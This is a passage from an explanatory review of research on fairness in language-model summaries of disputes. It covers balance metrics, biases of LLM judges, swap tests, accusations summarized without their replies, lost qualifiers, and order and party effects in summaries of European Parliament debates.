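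Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2023 or earlier: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003, Alpaca, three sizes of Llama 2, PaLM 2 and Claude Instant. Their six datasets include U.S. Supreme Court oral arguments and the Intelligence Squared public debates. All the models but Claude Instant summarized these transcripts in short segments. Between 95% and 98% of their summaries of the court arguments were unfair by BUR, compared with 84% to 91% for the public debates and 36% to 46% for Yelp restaurant reviews.

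These figures make the summaries look more unfair than they are. Under BUR, a summary fails if even one speaker falls below the threshold, and the transcripts have up to ten speakers, so a summary can fail by skipping a lawyer who spoke one sentence. The UER for the court arguments was only about 5 to 9 points. Claude Instant, which could take in entire transcripts, failed BUR on every public debate, with an average shortfall of only 2.4 points. However, when annotators broke a smaller sample of debate summaries into single facts and traced each to its speaker, between 60% and 100% of the summaries still failed BUR, depending on the model.

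Zhang and colleagues compared 100 human-written reference summaries of product and restaurant reviews with summaries by GPT-3.5, and the human summaries were not consistently fairer. By word matching, 95% of the human summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, compared with 68% of the model's. For Yelp, the figures were 68% and 21%. By BARTScore, the human summaries were slightly fairer, with 92% unfair against the model's 93% for Amazon and 56% against 64% for Yelp. These results are weak evidence that GPT-3.5 was fairer than people, but better evidence against using human summaries as a standard of balance, as is often done with ROUGE, because a model can earn a high score by reproducing the human writer's slant.

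### When one side repeats itself

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that proportional representation works badly when the input is repetitive. In their example, two thirds of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the negative third is spread evenly over four others. To give the positive reviews their proportional share, a summary has to mention one of their topics twice. Proportional representation ranks this repetitive summary above one that avoids the repetition and covers both groups about equally.

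Lawsuits contain a lot of this repetition. The homeowner may mention the leak in her claim, in her witness statement and in five emails, while the builder explains the skylight once. Measured by share of the record, she has seven times as much material on this issue, even though she has made only one point.

Li and colleagues therefore measure how much of each side's material the summary covers. A single sentence about the leak covers all seven of the homeowner's documents. Their method first has GPT-3.5 split the summary into simple sentences with one fact each. The software cuts every document into chunks of 100 words, and an entailment model estimates the probability that each chunk implies a given summary sentence. The highest probability among a document's chunks counts as that document's coverage by that sentence. Averaging over all the sentences, and over all the documents from side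 k, gives that side's coverage, c(k). The same average over every document gives the overall coverage, c. With K sides, their measure for a single summary is:

Equal Coverage = (1/K) × the sum over all sides of |c − c(k)|

A score of zero means the summary is perfectly fair. Suppose the homeowner and the builder filed the same number of documents, and average coverage is 0.40 for the homeowner's documents and 0.10 for the builder's. Then c is 0.25 and the summary scores 0.15.

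A second measure applies to a whole collection of summaries. For every document, the software subtracts the overall coverage in its case from the document's own coverage, which gives a positive number if the summary favoured that document. It then averages these differences over all the documents from side k in the collection, giving m(k):

Coverage Parity = (1/K) × the sum over all sides of |m(k)|

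If one summary is slanted against a builder by 0.15 and the next favours a builder by 0.15, the average Equal Coverage is 0.15, but Coverage Parity is zero because the two slants cancel out. A developer can use Coverage Parity to check whether a model consistently favours one side, but it doesn't help the first builder, whose only summary is still slanted.

To check Equal Coverage against human opinion, Li and colleagues picked 25 summaries of Amazon reviews for which it and proportional representation gave different results. Three annotators rated each summary for fairness, and their ratings matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and proportional representation in 8. The sample is small, and the reviews are much shorter than legal filings.

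Li and colleagues then tested thirteen models from 2024 or earlier, in the GPT, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Claude families, on reviews, tweets and news articles. Gemma 2 27B was the fairest by Equal Coverage, and Llama 2 70B was the fairest by Coverage Parity. They name Claude 3 Sonnet as the fairest overall, though it came third on one measure and second on the other.

The direction of the slant also varied with the kind of text. Most models gave too much weight to negative product reviews. All of them favoured left-leaning tweets, but most favoured right-leaning news articles. A test on one kind of text is evidently a poor guide to how a model will treat another. None of these datasets contained claims and defences.

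Li and colleagues also scored summaries made of sentences picked at random from the input. On all five datasets, these were at least as fair by Equal Coverage as the summaries from every language model. For news articles that took opposing stances on a claim, the random sentences scored 0.018 and the models between 0.112 and 0.142, where lower is fairer. Random sentences seldom make a good summary, but Equal Coverage only compares how well a summary covers each side. A summary that covered neither side would get a perfect zero, so a balance score means little without a coverage score.

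### Testing the scores themselves

A score is useful only if it rises when summaries get better. Ri and colleagues tested whether scores do this, using summaries whose quality they knew in advance. Five annotators marked the most important passages in 50 sets of political opinion articles, and a language model rewrote each passage as a key point. The researchers built 370 summaries, choosing how many real and false key points went into each. To make the false ones, they borrowed points from the opposing political side or reversed the meaning of real ones.

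They measured each score's rank correlation with the true values, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They also measured how often the better of two summaries of the same articles got the better score, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows some of their results, using the recall versions of ROUGE and BERTScore for coverage and the precision versions for faithfulness.

| Score | Coverage: correlation | Coverage: correct picks | Faithfulness: correlation | Faithfulness: correct picks |
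|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.47 | 78% | 0.33 | 71% |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 82% | 0.37 | 66% |
| SummaC (entailment) | 0.03 | 49% | −0.02 | 32% |
| AlignScore (factual consistency) | 0.26 | 50% | 0.65 | 77% |
| Language model as judge | 0.71 | 74% | 0.71 | 54% |

Mistral 7B, a small language model, had the highest correlation with coverage. Ri and colleagues conclude that such models are strong evaluators and that the traditional scores underperform. But BERTScore was better at picking the summary with more coverage, which is what someone choosing between two summaries needs. For faithfulness, Mistral's correlation was high but its picks were barely better than guessing, perhaps because a judge using a coarse scale gives both summaries in many pairs the same score. A larger judge, Llama 3.3 70B, reached a correlation of 0.74 for faithfulness but picked the better summary only 34% of the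 time. AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency, did well on both tests of faithfulness.

SummaC's failure is a reason for caution about entailment checks, including the one in Equal Coverage. Li and colleagues adopted SummaC's method of checking a document chunk by chunk for Equal Coverage, but they used a different entailment model and measured something else. They acknowledge that they could not check their model's accuracy on tweets or reviews because no suitable test data existed.

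Scores that correlated with coverage mostly did not correlate with faithfulness. ROUGE recall, for example, had a correlation of −0.04 with faithfulness. Evaluating a dispute summary requires at least one score each for coverage and faithfulness, and probably a third for balance, since each summary in this test presented only one political side.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a language model, called an LLM judge, to score or compare summaries. It can follow an argument, which word matching can't, but features unrelated to quality also influence its judgments.

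Length can bias language models that judge summaries. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four judges (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) then compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one won 57%.

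The preference for longer summaries may be partly justified, because a longer summary can contain more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which the longer answer was more complete, and each chose it in 88% to 100% of cases. Most also tended to prefer longer answers in general, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. If a judge prefers a 300-word summary to a 200-word one, it is hard to tell whether it chose the longer one for the builder's extra reply or for its length.

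The order in which a judge sees two summaries can also affect which one it prefers. Zarei and colleagues showed each pair to the judges in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, their choice changed with the order for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. They usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the summary placed first both times for 52% of pairs, and the one placed second both times for only 1%.

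Zarei and colleagues reduced this inconsistency by allowing ties and having the judge write an analysis of each summary before comparing them. Together, these steps cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% when the judges compared summaries one criterion at a time. Allowing ties without the analysis sometimes increased disagreement. Even with both steps, median disagreement was 43% on informativeness, meaning how much of the important content a summary keeps, compared with 4% on fluency. Balance depends heavily on which content a summary keeps, so the judges were least consistent on the criterion that matters most for summaries of disputes. The researchers did not compare any verdicts with human ones, so their results don't show whether the more consistent verdicts were also more accurate.

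Newer models judge more consistently. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found that their verdicts hardly changed when the order of two answers was swapped. The models compared pairs of answers to general questions, and one answer in each pair was known to be better. Zarei and colleagues' summaries were harder to choose between because they were nearly paraphrases of each other, so order could still affect verdicts on two similar summaries of a lawsuit.

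Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. All eight changed verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges, which makes them attractive for checking thousands of summaries. But legal disputes often involve emotional language, and a judge with this weakness could mark down a summary for quoting it.

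LLM judges may also prefer text that a model wrote. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), nine small models compared human summaries with machine-written ones of about the same length. A choice counted only if the judge made it again when the order of the summaries was swapped. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and for nearly all of them the preference for machine text grew as the two summaries shared fewer words. When the summaries were very similar, the judges mostly chose based on the order in which they appeared.

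It is hard to tell how much of this is bias, because the machine summaries may have been better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) raises the same problem for judges that seem to favour their own model family, citing evidence that simple comparisons can mix bias with real differences in quality. Zarei and colleagues looked for self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the only model that both wrote and judged summaries in their study. They found none, since its ratings of its own summaries were within 1.5 percentage points of the other judges' ratings. When comparing an AI summary with a law clerk's memo, it is safer to have people make at least some of the comparisons.

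### The swap test

The swap test checks a summary's balance without needing a perfect summary to compare it with. A researcher swaps the parties' names, or the order of their documents, and has the model summarize the altered record. If nothing else has changed, the summary should be as balanced as it was before the swap.

Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, took about 240,000 news articles that mentioned either Donald Trump or Joe Biden, replaced the politician's name with that of another president, and compared the summaries of the two versions. They tested four models from 2019 and 2020 (PreSumm, PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet), which are far weaker than current ones. The three models that write new sentences instead of only copying them from the article named Trump less often than they named other presidents in the same story.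 The summaries differed most when the article was mainly about the politician.

A difference between two such summaries isn't always unfair. Most of the models were more likely to use the title "Vice President" when the article was about Biden, even in articles from 2021, when he was president. This error comes from outdated knowledge about Biden, not hostility to him. Zhou and Tan do not interpret their results as showing bias against Trump or conservatives, and they leave open what an ideal pair of summaries would look like.

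A model can also write two different summaries of the same unaltered text, so a swap test needs a baseline. Lukassen and colleagues use a simple one for judges, which would also suit summaries. They send the original prompt twice and count how often the verdict changes by chance. They then subtract this from how often it changes after an alteration:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the alteration − share changed by repetition

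If a swap changes the balance of 30% of summaries and repetition changes it in 25%, the names account for only about 5 points.

The larger limitation is that a swap test detects only the influence of whatever the researcher swaps. Suppose a model favours whoever speaks first. If the researcher swaps the names "Smith" and "Jones" throughout the record, the summary will have the same slant with the names reversed, and the model will pass. Swapping the order of the documents will reveal the bias. But a model that tends to drop replies to accusations, wherever they appear and whoever makes them, will pass both tests even though its summaries are unfair to everyone who is accused.

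### Accusations without their answers

None of these scores directly measures whether a summary that includes an accusation also includes the reply to it. The version of the building summary with nearly equal coverage includes four allegations and none of the builder's replies to them. It would still get a perfect score for faithfulness and a good one for balance.

Speaker-by-speaker scoring would do somewhat better, because the builder's reconstructed case would lack the skylight and the design changes. But it would also lower the score for a trivial omission, and it can't detect that the missing passage answers a sentence the summary kept. The argument networks that Cunningham, Cross and colleagues built for parliamentary debates come closest to capturing this, since they record which argument attacks which. But they were designed to show whether a summary preserves the overall support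 for a proposal, and a summary can do that while dropping the answer to a particular charge.

A direct measure would take the allegations in the summary that the other side answered in the record, and count how many appear with their answers. The original 200-word summary would score 1 out of 4, the version with nearly equal coverage 0 out of 4, and the version built around the skylight, the design changes and the counterclaim 2 out of 2. This measure is simple to define, but matching each allegation to its reply is hard. A Scott Schedule pairs them in its layout, but in an ordinary record a person or a model has to find the pairs first, and any pair they miss is left out of the count.

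An answer introduced with a slanted verb such as "claims" would pass even this count, and would probably pass an entailment check too. The scores also don't reliably identify which points matter most, and Ri and colleagues had annotators choose the key points by hand.

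## Why a summary may keep an accusation and drop the answer

A summary can be unfair to the accused even if its writer favors neither party. An accusation such as "the new roof leaks" makes sense on its own, but the builder's answer that the skylight is to blame means little to someone who has not heard about the leak. A summary that includes the answer therefore has to mention the accusation too, but it can leave out the answer and still make sense.

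### Why neutral selection favours the accuser

A simple probability model, made up for illustration, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a summarizer selects each accusation and each answer independently, with the same probability p, whoever made it. If it selects an answer but not the accusation, it adds the accusation so that the answer makes sense. The table shows what happens to an accusation that the other side answered.

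| Outcome | Formula | p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation and answer both appear | p | 80% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Accusation appears alone | p(1 − p) | 16% | 25% | 21% | 9% |
| Neither appears | (1 − p)² | 4% | 25% | 49% | 81% |
| Share of printed accusations that stand unanswered | (1 − p)/(2 − p) | 17% | 33% | 41% | 47% |

The accusation and the answer both appear whenever the summarizer selects the answer. The accusation appears alone if the summarizer selects it but not the answer. The last row is the second row divided by the sum of the first two.

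About one in six printed accusations appears without its answer when the summarizer selects 80% of the points (p = 0.8), and nearly half do when it selects 10%. The summarizer treats both parties alike, but the result still favors the accuser, and more so in shorter summaries.

Under a tight word limit, the summarizer might drop an answer it selected without the accusation, instead of adding the accusation. This makes the result worse, because both then appear only if it selects both, with probability p². The share of accusations that appear without an answer becomes 1 − p, which is 70% at p = 0.3 and 90% at p = 0.1.

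In the 200-word summary of the building dispute, three of the four accusations appeared without the builder's reply. Under the first rule, with p = 0.3, chance alone would leave at least three of the four unanswered about 19% of the time. One lopsided summary is therefore weak evidence that a model is biased against defendants.

Real summarizers do not select each point independently of the others. A model that treats the roof as the main issue may include both the accusation and the answer, and if it always did so, no accusation would appear without its answer. But a model that treats the accusation as the main point and the answer as a detail would leave out the answer more often than the table suggests.

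The effect favours whoever makes the accusation, who is not always the claimant. The builder's counterclaim for £9,000 is an accusation too, and a short summary could easily drop any answer the homeowner gave. If each side accused the other equally often, the advantages would roughly cancel out, though readers would still see accusations without their answers on both sides. In the building dispute, the homeowner makes eight allegations and the builder makes one, so the effect would probably favour her.

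Treating each accusation and its answer as a single item, as a Scott Schedule does, removes the effect. *FREDSum* (2023) introduces a collection of French political debates with human-written summaries, and its annotators similarly had to include the main counterpoints. The paper discusses whether a summary should describe rebuttals or only the two positions, and whether an accurate summary should mention personal accusations unrelated to politics. It may be fairest to leave out both a minor accusation and its reply.

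*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) lists the kinds of key facts to look for in different types of text. For interviews, it separates the speakers' main arguments from counterarguments and the responses to them. This makes a missing reply easier to notice, but if the list doesn't link each reply to the argument it answers, a summary can still include one without the other.

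### When one side files first or repeats itself

The accuser often has another advantage, which is that their document usually comes first in the record because an answer has to follow an accusation. Researchers have measured how much the order of documents changes what a model keeps.

Repetition could matter more. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the homeowner mentions the leak in seven documents and the builder explains the skylight in one. If the summarizer selects each mention independently with probability p = 0.3, it has a 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%, chance of including at least one of hers. His explanation still has a 30% chance. Among summaries that include the accusation, the explanation or both, the share with only the accusation rises from 41%, if she mentions the leak once, to 68%. At p = 0.1, it rises from 47% to 82%.

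If the builder also explains the skylight seven times, the figure at p = 0.3 falls to 8%. Repetition would make no difference if the model treated all seven mentions as one point, so the size of the effect depends on how well the model merges duplicates.

However, repetition is sometimes evidence, and merging duplicates can discard it. If seven unconnected visitors each saw water coming through the roof, a reader should know that there were seven of them, whereas seven emails from the homeowner are still one person's word. A summarizer that only counts mentions treats these cases the same way, as does one that merges all the mentions into "the roof leaks".

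### How qualifiers and attributions disappear

A summary can also hurt the accused by making the accusation sound more certain. Readers who see the word "alleges" can tell that somebody may dispute the point. If a summary drops both that word and the answer, readers have no sign of a dispute.

The best-known evidence that models remove qualifiers comes from science, so it bears on lawsuits only indirectly. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They checked each text for three kinds of broad conclusion: a claim about a whole category with no number or quantifier, a finding in the present tense instead of the past, or a recommendation. One original reported that two weekly doses of the drug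 dulaglutide had improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. The table shows results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a broad conclusion.

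| Model | Broad conclusions, simple request | Broad conclusions, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model that Peters and Chin-Yee tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The problem is not inevitable, because summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Two other models from 2025, ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had rates of 41% and 40% with the simple request.

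For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for doctors, which did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The models might have compared better with press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate.

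The same changes would matter in a lawsuit. A summary could turn "The roof leaked twice in March" into "the roof leaks", which drops the number and makes the problem sound ongoing. But a lawsuit has an opposing party and a scientific finding does not, and a model might preserve "alleges" more reliably than "in this sample".

In a later study, *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated unqualified generalizations higher than laypeople and experts did, which might explain why models use so many. The study advises caution when summarizing science with ChatGPT-5, a newer model than any that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. However, this evidence is about how models rate sentences, not how often they drop qualifiers from a summary.

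In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured the loss of qualifiers more directly. They collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 statements such as "possible pneumonia", and sorted the wording into five levels of certainty. GPT-OSS-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then summarized the documents for clinicians. In one condition, the models were also told to preserve uncertain statements and not make them definite. The table gives the range across the three models.

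| Result | Plain instruction | Instruction to preserve uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions from the source that the summary mentions | 50–55% | 59–68% |
| Of those, same level of certainty | 43–46% | 56–63% |
| Of those, stated as definite | 38–42% | 24–29% |

The errors mostly ran in one direction. Models added uncertainty to only about 2% of the conditions they mentioned. BERTScore, a standard score, was around 82% in every condition, so it did little to reveal the problem. The exact percentages are less certain than the direction, because software extracted the statements and was right 82% of the time in a sample that reviewers checked.

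Instructing models to preserve uncertainty helped in Du and colleagues' study, but asking for accuracy backfired with most models in Peters and Chin-Yee's. This may be because the first instruction specified which words to protect, while "do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify what counts as an inaccuracy. The two studies used different models and texts, so this is only a guess.

Du and colleagues included "denies" among the words they looked for, but they do not report separate results for it. Such results would be a poor guide to lawsuits, where a builder's denial that his roof leaks means that the point is in dispute. Their scheme groups "denies" with "no" and "without", because a doctor who writes that a patient denies chest pain normally means that the patient has none.

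Models remove some kinds of qualifiers more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summarizing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos removed conversational hedges, while formal ones became slightly more frequent. If this holds for disputes, a summary could remove more of the doubt from a witness's "I sort of thought it was the skylight" than from a lawyer's "it may have been the skylight".

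Attributions can disappear in the same way. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists rated answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant problems with separating opinions from facts or attributing them in 6% of answers, and with missing context in 14%. In one example, Copilot presented the White House's account of how it set its tariffs as fact, without attributing it or mentioning that several economists had refuted it. But the assistants were answering questions, not summarizing a fixed record, so Copilot may never have retrieved the economists' rebuttal.

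No published study appears to have measured how often models drop "alleges" or "denies" when they summarize a dispute, but there are isolated examples. In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) found a GPT-3.5 summary that described one of four alleged masterminds of a terrorist attack as "the" mastermind. They were studying how to trace sentences back to their sources and do not give a rate for this kind of error.

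### How readers respond to accusations and denials

In 1981, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to rate political candidates after reading newspaper headlines about them. Some headlines were accusations, such as that a candidate had links to the Mafia. Others were questions about whether a candidate had done something wrong, denials of wrongdoing, or harmless statements. The questions damaged a candidate's image almost as much as the accusations did. The denials did less damage but still left a worse impression than the harmless headlines.

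Readers thought better of a candidate after a denial than after an accusation, which gives some support to the English rule that a judge must put the defence case to the jury. The finding also suggests that printing the answer does not fully undo the harm, which is another reason to leave out trivial accusations.

The content of the answer matters too. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, even when they remembered the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was weaker when the messages also gave another cause, arson.

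A summary that says only "the builder denies this" may therefore help him much less than one that includes his claim that the water comes from the skylight. That claim gives readers another explanation for the leak, so it is probably worth the extra words.

Neither experiment used a lawsuit or a summary by a language model. The correction in the warehouse story was true, but a party's answer may be false, so a reader who still suspects the builder after reading his explanation may not be making a mistake.

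### How much direct evidence there is

There is very little direct evidence on how models' summaries treat accusations and their answers. In their study of parliamentary argument networks, Cunningham and colleagues report that a summary by Claude Haiku kept three arguments for a proposal but only one against it, while a summary by Claude Sonnet was more balanced. A single case can't show how often this happens, and this one involved arguments about a proposal rather than an accusation against a person.

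One obstacle is that people disagree about which statement answers which. Cunningham and colleagues had three experts in EU politics label 481 pairs of arguments as support, attack or neither. Two experts labeled each pair, and they agreed 77% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final labels for 74% of the pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheaper model that the researchers then used to build the argument networks, matched 68%. Any count of missing answers based on labels like these would contain many errors.

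Some of the study's measures can also fail to detect a missing answer. Each argument has a strength between 0 and 1, which attacks lower and support raises. In the study's examples, proposals start at 0.5 and speakers' arguments at 0.2. In the building dispute, the position that the builder did the work properly would start at 0.5. The allegation about the roof attacks that position, and the skylight answer attacks the allegation. The answer lowers the allegation's strength from 0.2 to 0.16, which leaves the builder's position at 0.42, compared with 0.40 if the summary drops the answer. One measure allows a difference of up to 0.1, and another checks only whether the position stays below 0.5, so neither would detect the omission.

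Two of the study's other measures would detect the lost reply in a case this small. The share of arguments on the builder's side would fall from one half to zero, and his position would no longer have a defence against the attack. But the debates in the study have between 107 and 198 arguments each, so losing one reply would barely change that share.

Researchers have found that summaries of legal documents can favor one party when the instruction does not say who will read them. Dropped answers could cause this, but so could the choice of issues or the wording.

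## Experiments on whose views are left out

Experiments on omitted views mostly use parliamentary speeches, news articles, tweets and survey answers, which are available in bulk and often come with a label for the speaker's party or opinion. Legal records rarely have such labels. These experiments can show that a model leaves out some people more than others, but it is much harder to show why.

Suppose 25 members of a parliament debate a fishing quota. The only member who opposes it speaks thirteenth and belongs to a small right-wing party, and a language model's summary does not mention her. Her view may have been too rare to include, her speech may have come at a bad point in the transcript, or the model may favour other parties. A researcher could test these explanations by adding speeches that agree with hers, moving her speech to the start, or changing only her party's name. The remedy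 depends on the cause. Reordering the transcript helps a member who spoke at a bad moment, but not one whose party the model disfavours. If she was alone in her view, leaving it out of a short summary may be right.

### Fifty debates in the European Parliament

The study in which Cunningham and colleagues introduced speaker-by-speaker scoring is also the fullest test on parliamentary debates. They used 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from 50 debates in 2005 and 2006, or about 25 speeches per debate. They chose old debates because they wanted every speech in both English and its original language, and the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, each summarized every debate by four methods, once from the English transcript and once from the multilingual one, producing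 2,000 summaries.

An order effect is a change in what a summary keeps that comes from where a passage stands in the input. To measure it, the researchers fitted a curve to the speakers' scores:

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here μ is the expected BERTScore between a speech and a second model's reconstruction of it from the summary, and x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If place made no difference, β₁ and β₂ would be zero. For Claude Sonnet 4 with flat summarization, the right-hand side is −0.174 − 4.410x + 3.311x², so the expected score is 0.46 at the start of a debate and 0.17 in the middle. The table shows the same calculation for all five models, using the published coefficients.

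| Model | Flat: start | Flat: middle | Flat: end | Two-level: start | Two-level: middle | Two-level: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

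With flat summarization, every model except GPT-5 represented speakers in the middle of the debate worst. The Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and omitted many in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues call GPT-5 an exception in one place and count it among the affected models in another. Its coefficients show a small but statistically significant decline in representation over the debate, with no significant dip in the middle. GPT-5 also represented its worst-placed speakers nearly as well as Claude Sonnet 4 represented its best-placed ones. Summary length could explain some of that gap, since a longer summary has room for more speakers.

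The experiments kept the speeches in their original order, so the effects of a speech's position and its importance can't be fully separated. Debates in the European Parliament usually open with the member responsible for the report, and the party groups' chosen speakers come before other members. A good summary might reasonably give these people more space. But importance can't fully explain the results, because some models favoured early speeches while others favoured late ones in the same debates.

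The simplest remedy, telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers", did not significantly change the order effect for any of them. With GPT-5 the instruction did some harm, lowering the expected score of a speaker in the middle from 0.42 to 0.28. Perhaps GPT-5 mentioned everyone more briefly, but the study does not test this.

Two-level hierarchical summarization, which fills in a template for each speech and then summarizes by theme, worked better and flattened the curves for every model. With Claude Sonnet 4, speakers in the middle gained a good deal, but those at the start lost almost as much. With Claude Haiku 4.5, speakers at the start lost 0.09 and those in the middle gained only 0.03, so the summaries became more even mainly because they represented early speakers less closely.

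The one-level version, which goes straight from the templates to the final summary, is less dependable. It flattened GPT-5's curve but did not significantly change the order effect in the Claude models. It strengthened the effect in the small models. For example, Phi-4's expected score for the last speaker rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while the score for the middle stayed at 0.08. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that hierarchical summarization reduces the order effect in all five models, but their coefficients support this only for the two-level version. The one-level version probably does worse because its templates still reach the final step in speaking order, whereas the two-level method first regroups their contents by theme.

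All these results depend on BERTScore, and a score of 0.42 does not mean that the summary kept 42% of a speaker's points. The score also can't show whether the lost material was the speaker's main argument or only thanks to the chair. The debate transcripts have been public for about twenty years, so the models may have trained on them, and a model might summarize a familiar debate differently from a new one.

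### Speakers of smaller languages and parties of the right

Cunningham and colleagues also sorted the languages of the debates into four levels by number of Wikipedia articles, a rough guide to how much text in each language the models had trained on. Speakers of languages with fewer articles scored lower, though speaking order had a larger effect. With the two small models, speakers in the middle of a debate scored so poorly that no difference between languages was detectable there. Hierarchical summarization helped little, except for medium-level languages with Claude Haiku 4.5.

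The researchers expected the penalty to disappear when the models worked from the official English translations. It did not, which makes it doubtful that the models were struggling to read the smaller languages. The translations may have lost some of the content, since the Parliament often translated through an intermediate language. The measurement could also explain the penalty, because the researchers compared every reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using a multilingual scoring model that may handle English better than, say, Estonian. The experiment can't show whether a low score came from the summary neglecting a speaker or from an error in the scoring.

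Both Claude models represented members of left-of-centre parties better than other members. Phi-4 did so only with hierarchical summarization, because its flat summaries left out so many speakers that party made no measurable difference. After fixing the order effect, developers should therefore test again for party differences.

The summaries had higher recall for left-of-centre members, meaning that they included more of what those members had said. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the summaries are biased in whose views they include but don't misstate those views. The evidence for biased inclusion is better than the evidence against misstatement. Speakers whom a summary ignores get perfect precision, so a party whose members are often left out looks accurately reported. Comparing precision only among speakers who appear in the summaries would be a fairer test of misstatement.

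It is also unclear whether the models disfavour the right because of its politics. The calculation adjusts for when each person spoke but not for language, so a party with many speakers of smaller languages could score lower for that reason. Parties may also differ in how long their members speak and how many concrete proposals they make. A test that attributes the same speech to different parties would help settle this.

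### Arguments against a proposal

Summaries can underrepresent members who oppose a proposal, whatever their party. In their later work on argument networks, Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku for plain summaries of two European Parliament debates, then compared the arguments for and against each numbered paragraph of the proposal. In one debate, supporting arguments averaged 53% of the total in the transcript, 52% in Sonnet's summary and 58% in Haiku's. In the other, the figures were 50%, 52% and 65%. By this measure, Sonnet kept the balance well, while Haiku underrepresented the opposing arguments.

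The results are more alarming on the measure of strength, where 0.5 means evenly balanced. The seven paragraphs listed from the second debate all scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the transcript. They scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in Haiku's summary, as if almost everyone had agreed, and between 0.52 and 0.90 in Sonnet's.

Part of this shift comes from the formula. If n separate arguments each have a strength of 0.2, their combined strength is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. With 30 arguments for a proposal and 20 against, both sides have combined strengths close to 1 that nearly cancel out, so the proposal scores 0.505. A summary that keeps 6 for and 4 against has the same ratio, but the proposal scores 0.574. Even a proportional summary can make a contested proposal look a little more settled. This effect is far too small to explain scores around 0.9, so Haiku probably did leave out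 real opposition.

Opposing arguments made up about half of the total, so rarity can't explain the loss. The placement of the speeches might explain it, because nobody changed their order. The test covered only two debates, and Haiku itself sorted the arguments into support and attack, so the result justifies a larger test more than it supports a conclusion about Claude models in general.

### Changing only the order

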